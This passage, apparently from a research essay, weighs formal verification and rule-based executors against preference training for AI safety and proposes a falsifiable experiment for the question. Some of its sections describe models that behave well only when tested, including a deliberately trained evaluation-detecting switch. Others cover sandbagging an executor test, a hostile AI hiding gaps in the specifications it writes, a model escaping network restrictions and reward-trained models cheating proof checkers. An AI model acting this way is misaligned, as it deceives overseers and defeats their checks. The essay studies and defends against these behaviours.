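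The thesis also says that AI's usefulness in this work depends on how aligned and reliable it is. A proof checker removes the need to trust the AI's proofs, but not its specifications. In DeepMind's project, the AI flagged about 1% of the codebase for people to review. A hostile AI that both drafted the specifications and chose which parts people saw could put a gap in the other 99%. If people reviewed a random 1% instead, they would usually miss a single gap. Until people can audit specifications more thoroughly, a proof-based replacement for preference training will partly depend on preference-trained models.

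### When adoption would pay

Suppose a flaw in a company's software would cause damage D, and a proof would lower the yearly chance of this from p₀ to p₁. The company pays a share s of any damage. Each year the proof costs C, and the restrictions that come with it prevent useful work worth W. The company gains from the proof if

s · D · (p₀ − p₁) > C + W.

Suppose the damage would be £50 million and the proof cuts its yearly chance from 2% to 0.5%. The proof then prevents an average of £750,000 of damage a year. If C is £250,000 and W is £50,000, the total is £300,000, and the proof is clearly worth having. But a company that pays only a fifth of the damage would save just £150,000, so it would refuse to spend the £300,000.

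The company would change its mind if a law made it pay for all the damage, which would raise its saving to £750,000, or if AI made the proof ten times cheaper, which would bring the total cost down to £75,000. Cheaper proofs would not reduce W, however. If a gate stopped an office assistant from doing work worth £1 million a year, the company would reject the gate even if the proof were free and the company were fully liable. The tasks that agents could no longer complete under CaMeL are an example of such lost work.

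Liability also works poorly for the worst outcomes, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. If an accident would cost society £100 billion and the company is worth £1 billion, the company would bear only 1% of the loss, so it has too little financial incentive to prevent the accident. For such risks, it makes more sense to require a certificate before anyone may sell or operate a machine.

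The rule would have to state what the proof must cover. If it required only "formally verified" software, companies would have a reason to choose the weakest specification that qualified. Inc. Russia reports a similar warning from June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on seL4 and now run the verification company Proofcraft. They fear that developers who let AI write the specifications will get a false sense of security. Buyers would also need evidence that a certificate describes the product they are using. Ammann's thesis lists providing this evidence among the unsolved problems.

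Proofs are most attractive for small programs with many users, who each bear only a tiny part of the cost. In *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, astrangeattractor recommends verifying widely used programs of under 200,000 lines with definite plans for adoption. A company could also prove an executor correct once and keep using it after replacing the AI model behind it, as long as the rules and the connections to other systems stay the same.

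Some companies may want proofs even without a new law. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to increase the demand for proofs, because he would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it. A proof that saves enough hours of review could make C negative. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), one enthusiast's account of his own chip project, reports that this happened there and that verification became essential to working at the speed of AI agents.

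Established companies have had less encouraging results. According to Inc. Russia, Apple verified a cryptographic library but has to be cautious about updating it, because the checks take so long. Will Wilson, who runs the testing company Antithesis, says the company spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and that its own tests then found more faults. Investors are more optimistic, and have put $70 million into the start-up &Truth and $295 million into Harmonic. Nvidia and other chipmakers are trying out Harmonic's verification agent. These start-ups sell software and chips with fewer bugs, which customers already want. A gatekeeper that blocks some of a general-purpose assistant's answers would first need customers willing to pay for it.

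## What a falsifiable test would require

Developers of executors and verification gates usually offer prospective buyers a count of failures as evidence that the system works. Some of these counts would be zero no matter how much harm the system did.

### Results that are true by construction

Suppose a developer reports that an agent made 10,000 payments through the payment executor without a violation. If "violation" means a payment that breaks the executor's rules, this result follows from the design, because the executor carries out only payments that satisfy the rules. An agent that picked accounts and amounts at random would have no violations either. The trial could still reveal a bug in the executor or a way around it, but it can't show that the rules prevent harm.

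The rate of harm is a sum of two parts:

P(harm) = P(harm from a forbidden action) + P(harm from a permitted action).

A working executor prevents only the harm that forbidden actions would cause. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 payments, 40 of which would harm the company. The rules forbid 25 of these, which would go to strangers' accounts. They permit the other 15, which pay an invoice twice or pay for goods that never arrived. The developer can truthfully report no violations even though 15 harmful payments went through. The number could rise above 15 if the model looks for permitted alternatives when the forbidden payments fail.

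An executor that refuses every payment also scores zero, so a safety score means little without a usefulness score from the same trial.

### What a trial without failures shows

Suppose testers count actual harm instead, and find none in n independent trials. The upper bound used earlier is the value of p, the true chance of harm in each trial, at which such a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

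(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. In one published test of an executor, 6,240 authorisation requests produced no successful bypass, which puts the true rate below about 1 in 2,000, and only for requests like those in the test.

The trials have to be independent, which matters especially for deterministic systems. If a deterministic executor blocks an attack once, it will block an exact copy of that attack in the same state every time, so repeating the trial adds no evidence. Running 100 different attacks 100 times each therefore counts as 100 trials, not 10,000, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 3% rather than 0.03%.

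A clean record also supports only modest claims about the future. If testers start out treating every failure rate as equally likely, a system that has run for t hours without failing will run for another u hours with probability

t / (t + u).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours and about a 9% chance of another 10,000. Testers who know how the system works can justify more confidence, but that confidence rests on their knowledge as well as on the trial. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that people can scientifically justify claiming only "relatively modest" levels of reliability.

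For the most dangerous failures, statistical testing would take impractically long. NASA's Butler and Finelli (1993) argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that such testing can't establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. To support a rate of one failure in a billion hours, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer. Butler and Finelli also found that reliability growth models, which predict future failures from the rate at which testers have been finding and fixing faults, still require excessive testing.

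Kalra and Paddock made a similar calculation for self-driving cars in 2016. American drivers then averaged 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so driverless cars would need to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show they were no worse. Waymo's cars had driven about that far by June 2026, after years of service.

A clean record's value as evidence also depends on who has tried to break the system. Gostev, in *What the world can learn from an 1851 locksmith*, describes a padlock that hung in the window of Joseph Bramah's London shop for 61 years, with a notice offering two hundred guineas to anyone who could open it without the key. In 1851 the American locksmith Alfred Charles Hobbs opened it after 51 hours of work spread over 16 days. The earlier failures therefore reflected the skill of the earlier lock-pickers as well as the strength of the lock.

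### Models that behave well only in tests

A model might also respond to signs that someone is testing it. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that behavioural tests can't always distinguish an aligned system from a misaligned one. The theorem assumes that testers observe only a finite set of situations, that models can respond to cues associated with testing, and that two models exist that act identically in every tested situation but differently elsewhere. The last assumption is nearly the same as the conclusion, so the theorem doesn't establish how likely such a pair is.

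In a simulation that illustrates the problem, two agents cross a grid containing deadly lava. Guardrails always surround the safe bridge in the test layouts, but only half the time in the layouts that represent real use. One agent always avoids the lava. The other avoids it when there are plenty of guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut.

| Agent | Failures in the test layouts | Failures in the layouts for real use |
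|---|---|---|
| Always avoids lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Avoids lava when it sees guardrails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

Each figure comes from 100,000 runs. More runs with guardrails wouldn't have helped, because the two agents really do behave alike there.

Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to output "refuse" when its instructions said it was being evaluated and "comply" when they said it was deployed. After about 1,500 training examples, it chose the right label every time on new requests. But when the statements about evaluation or deployment were reworded, it gave the right label only 15.9% of the time and no valid label in two-thirds of cases. Such a switch is therefore easy to train, though this one depended heavily on exact wording. Santos-Grueiro built it deliberately, so it isn't evidence that ordinary training produces one.

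Testers can reduce the problem by making tests look more like real use. Let I be the mutual information between what the model observes and whether it is in a test, a measure of how much the observations reveal about this. Let V be the largest difference, between tests and real use, in the probability of any kind of action. Then

V ≤ √(2I),

with I measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If I is 0.005, V is at most 0.1, so an action that never happens in tests could still happen up to 10% of the time in real use. The square root makes progress slow. To bring V down to one in a thousand, testers would have to cut I to 0.0000005, or a ten-thousandth of its earlier value.

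This argument mainly weakens the case for relying on preference training alone, because much of the evidence that it is safe comes from how models behave in tests. A system that follows fixed rules can also behave differently when tested. In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and to control pollution fully only during them. But anyone with access to an executor's code can look for such a switch. Santos-Grueiro suggests looking for something similar in language models by examining their internal activity, but doesn't claim that current methods are good enough.

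The theorem doesn't undermine a formal proof about a program, but the problem returns if the proof's world model has to cover people or other AI systems. A model can also make an executor look better than it is by holding back its best attack during a test.

### A two-factor experiment

The experiment described here is a new proposal that no party to the dispute has endorsed. It varies whether developers have trained the model on preferences and whether an executor controls its actions. The four resulting systems all do the same work in a simulated company with imitation money, suppliers, customers and fraudsters.

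The models need to be equally capable. Developers would start from one pretrained model and train two copies on office tasks that a program can check, such as balancing an account. They would then train one copy further on human preferences (the trained model) and leave the other as it is (the plain model). The pretraining text must date from before preference-trained chatbots became common, or exclude their output as far as possible. Otherwise, the plain model could learn their habits by imitation.

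The reason for testing all four combinations is easiest to see with invented results, here the number of harmful outcomes per 100 tasks.

| Model | Without the executor | With the executor |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 20 | 8 |
| Trained | 4 | 2 |

A developer who tested only the plain model could truthfully report that the executor prevents 60% of the harm. But the plain model with the executor still does twice as much harm as the trained model without the executor, and four times as much as the trained model with it. In this example, dropping the training would be a mistake, even though the executor works.

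If the executor can fully replace training, the plain model with the executor should match the trained model with the same executor on both harm and usefulness. Some supporters of replacement might prefer to compare the plain model and executor with the trained model alone, since that is the system they want to replace. That standard is easier to meet, though meeting it would still be an achievement. But if training reduced harm even with the executor in place, safety would be a reason to keep both.

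The experiment should also include a third model trained to cause harm without getting caught. The executor is supposed to work whatever the model's goals are, and a plain model might never try the attack that would defeat the executor. Testing this model needs stronger containment than an ordinary office simulation does, given that an OpenAI research model got through a gap in its network restrictions in September 2026.

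### Conditions for a fair result

Judges must decide what counts as harm without seeing the executor's rules or knowing which system produced an outcome. They should also count harm from inaction, such as unpaid rent. They could still favour the trained model, because preference training rewards answers that people like, and a friendly explanation may make a bad decision look reasonable. The experiment should therefore use facts the testers planted where possible. If the testers know which invoices are fraudulent, they can calculate the loss from the accounts without reading what the model wrote.

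The rule writers must finish before they see the test tasks. If they could add a rule after each failure, the rules would eventually fit the test perfectly, and the score would show little about how well they work on new cases. Correcting the rules is reasonable, but the corrected version needs a fresh set of tasks.

The parties also need to agree in advance on a minimum level of usefulness, such as completing 90% as many tasks as the trained model does without an executor. The minimum has to cover more than one kind of task, because a single score can mislead, as nuPlan's conflicting rankings of driving software showed.

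The test also needs a complete list of assumptions and a way to check each one during the test. Several systems discussed earlier failed even though their proofs were valid, because an assumption was false. Without a list, supporters could explain away any failure by naming an assumption afterwards. If the system fails while every assumption holds, that counts against the proof or its implementation. A failure caused by a false assumption doesn't invalidate the proof, but it still counts as harm because the company loses the same money.

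Outside testers should get the rules, the code and a reward for each harmful outcome they cause. Many claims about executors can't yet be tested this way. For example, one independent developer says a rule-based safety council verifies its own rules on every decision in under 50 milliseconds, but hasn't published the code because of a pending patent. The company selling the executor shouldn't choose the testers or be able to stop them from publishing.

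The testers must also show that they would notice a failure. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, which relays an Ars Technica report, Google DeepMind's researchers checked this by applying their method to older versions of the Signal messaging app with known faults. The method identified the faults, and the proof failed while they were present. In the office experiment, someone could secretly disable one of the executor's rules for part of the test. If the testers reported no more harm than usual, their other results would deserve little trust.

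### How many tasks

Two systems never produce exactly the same results, so the parties must agree on how large a difference still counts as a match. Suppose they expect harm in about 2% of tasks and accept a margin of one percentage point. They want only a 5% chance of declaring a match if the plain model's harm rate is really one point higher, and a 90% chance of declaring one if the rates are equal. The usual approximation for the number of tasks per system is

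n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2p(1 − p) / m²,

where p is the expected rate of harm and m is the margin. The numbers 1.645 and 1.282 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 90%. With p = 0.02 and m = 0.01, n is about 3,360.

If the trained model with the executor caused harm in 65 of its 3,360 tasks, the verdict on full replacement would depend on the number of tasks in which the plain model caused harm.

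| Harmful tasks, plain model with the executor | Estimated difference, in percentage points | Range compatible with the data | Verdict on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 | 0.1 | −0.5 to 0.7 | Match |
| 90 | 0.7 | 0.1 to 1.3 | Undecided |
| 130 | 1.9 | 1.3 to 2.6 | Refuted |

The ranges are 90% confidence intervals, which leave a 5% chance of error at each end. The undecided result matters because a small experiment would often produce it, and supporters might then present the lack of a proven difference as a match.

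The four main combinations require 13,440 runs. If a judge spends ten minutes on each, judging them all takes 2,240 hours, or a little over a year of one person's work. An AI company could afford this, but the number of tasks needed rises quickly as harms get rarer. For a harm that happens once in 1,000 tasks, with a margin of half that rate, each system would need about 68,000 tasks. No experiment of this kind could compare rates of one in a billion.

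An executor can partly make up for this by limiting the size of a loss. Suppose testers observe 3,000 independent days without a fraudulent payment, so the true rate is probably below one day in 1,000. If the executor caps payments at £5,000 a day, the average loss to fraud is then at most £5 a day. Without a cap, the same record would put no limit on the average loss, because fraud on a single day could cost any amount.

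### What would refute each position

| Position | Result that would refute it for these tasks |
|---|---|
| Full replacement | The plain model with the executor does more harm than the trained model with it, by more than the margin, or is less useful than the floor allows |
| Partial replacement | A hazard that the rules are supposed to cover gets through more often than their authors promised, with any of the models |
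| Rules as an addition to training | The executor doesn't reduce the trained model's harm, or makes it less useful than the floor allows |
| Preference training is enough | The executor clearly reduces the trained model's harm while leaving it useful enough |
| A gate with a proven bound ε | Violations are clearly more frequent than ε while all the listed assumptions hold |
| No gate can be both safe and useful | The plain model behind a gate matches the trained model on harm and meets the usefulness floor |

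A test of guaranteed safe AI would replace the executor with a verification gate. The approach's supporters make the most precise promises, which are also the easiest to refute. If a gate limits the chance of a violation to ε per task, the chance of seeing any violation in n tasks is at most nε. With ε at one in a million and n at 1,000, that chance is at most 0.1%. One clear violation would therefore be strong evidence against the guarantee, while a thousand tasks without one would be almost no evidence that the rate is that low.

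A position can also hold for one kind of work and fail for another. If the plain model matched the preference-trained one at paying invoices, people could reasonably drop preference training for an agent that only pays invoices, but they would not know whether the same holds for medical advice. The claim that preference training can be replaced in all AI requires a match in every kind of work, so one failure in a well-run test would refute it.

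### From the simulation to real use

A match in the simulation should be followed by a staged trial in a real company. At first the system would only recommend payments, and employees would decide whether to make them. It could then make small payments that the bank can reverse, and later larger ones. Before each stage, the parties would predict the rate of harmful outcomes and agree on how many would end the trial. If the actual rate is well above the prediction, they have measured part of the deployment gap, and the simulation needs correcting before anyone relies on it again.

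Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of plans to control very capable AI, argues in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) that people can't learn from an experiment whose failure kills everyone. All such experiments therefore test AI systems that couldn't win against humanity, and that would know this if they reasoned correctly. A system that could win would be in a different situation and might behave differently. Similarly, repaying a ten-dollar loan doesn't show that someone can be trusted with a billion dollars, because a thief would have reason to repay the small loan and wait for the larger one.

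The objection seems right that success in a simulated office wouldn't show that an executor could hold a system far more capable than any its designers had tested. But a failure would still count, since an executor that a present-day model can get around is unlikely to stop a stronger one. People who replied to Yudkowsky also pointed out that his argument doesn't settle how much carries over from weaker systems to stronger ones, which is a question of degree. The objection applies to preference training as much as to executors. Supporters of proofs can say that a theorem holds however clever the adversary is, but its assumptions may fail against a cleverer one, as timing attacks on verified software have shown.

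### Wagers and milestones

Participants in this debate have set some public tests of their own. Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 paper ended with a list of challenge problems, and *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) followed with 14 projects. The project closest to the experiment proposed here would show that an adversary with specified abilities can't push a system into a specified unsafe state. But if the designers also specify the unsafe state, the demonstration could succeed because of how they defined it, while other kinds of harm continue.

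Another of the projects is a mechanical lock that provably can't be picked. Hatfield-Dodds doubted that anyone would succeed and called the lock "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach". Omohundro declined to bet, explaining that he meant such projects should happen, not that they would. Goldhaber took the bet, putting up $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000.

Hatfield-Dodds and Goldhaber have a bet about whether someone can design a lock and prove that it resists mechanical picking. The design has to allow at least a thousand different keys. Hatfield-Dodds wins if, by the end of 2026, nobody has produced such a design with a proof and made at least three copies of the lock. If the locks exist, experts may study the design and have until the end of 2027 to try to pick one. Goldhaber wins if credible attempts fail, and Hatfield-Dodds wins if one succeeds. The bet was still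 open in November 2026.

At these stakes, Goldhaber comes out ahead on average if his chance of winning is above one in eleven, or about 9%, so he could accept the bet while expecting to lose it. If Hatfield-Dodds wins because experts pick a verified lock, that is direct evidence that a proof about a physical object can miss something important. But Hatfield-Dodds could also win because nobody builds one, and the reason for that may just be that nobody wanted to pay for it.

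The bet also has a small specification gap. Another participant asked whether a custom-built device that defeats the lock in an unexpected way would count as picking it. Someone else replied that defining "picking" is a large part of the verification problem, so the bettors let an arbiter judge whether the proof's definition is adequate.

*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* (2026) describes a smaller wager on the reliability of proof checking. Two formal-methods specialists, Max and Thomas, bet $256 on whether a flawed AI-written proof in the language Lean will fool experts within a year. To count, the proof must pass Comparator, a tool that checks a submitted proof against a trusted statement of the theorem. At least two experienced Lean programmers must also examine and discuss the proof, and the flaw must go unnoticed for at least 48 hours.

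Max expects this to happen because AI companies reward models for proofs that Lean accepts, and models trained on rewards tend to find ways to cheat. Thomas agrees that models will try and that Lean has more bugs to find. But he thinks experts will catch the cheating in time, because Lean lets them inspect a proof in many ways and a trick that survives one inspection usually fails another. There is already one example, a fake result on the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. It exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, but everyone who reviewed it could find the trick.

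This wager also remains open, with a deadline in 2027. If Max wins because of a bug in Lean, that would weaken the argument that people can accept proofs from an AI they don't trust, though several independent checkers would reduce that risk. If the cause is instead a theorem that doesn't mean what readers think it means, it would be another specification gap, which no checker can fix.

Some of the supporters' expectations were for dates that have now passed. In 2024 Goldhaber and Omohundro described a hopeful scenario for 2025 in which groups adapt an open AI model to rewrite existing software with proofs, and "the world's software vulnerabilities rapidly disappear". They presented this as a possibility, not a forecast, and it didn't happen. According to Gostev, Anthropic claimed in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities, including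 one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. More than 99% of them were still unpatched.

They also suggested that by about 2026, an AI tool might be able to produce a verified program for controlling an industrial process in an afternoon, given a specification. The half-day verification of Signal's protocol suggests that this speed was a reasonable guess for some software, but a proof about a factory would also need a model of the machinery.

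In a talk also called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) said his team was turning Signal into "the first ever formally verified messaging app". UA.News reports that Google DeepMind's four-week proof project covered individual parts of the protocol and not the whole app, so it doesn't meet that milestone. Even a verified messaging app would be evidence about proofs of ordinary software, not about replacing preference training.
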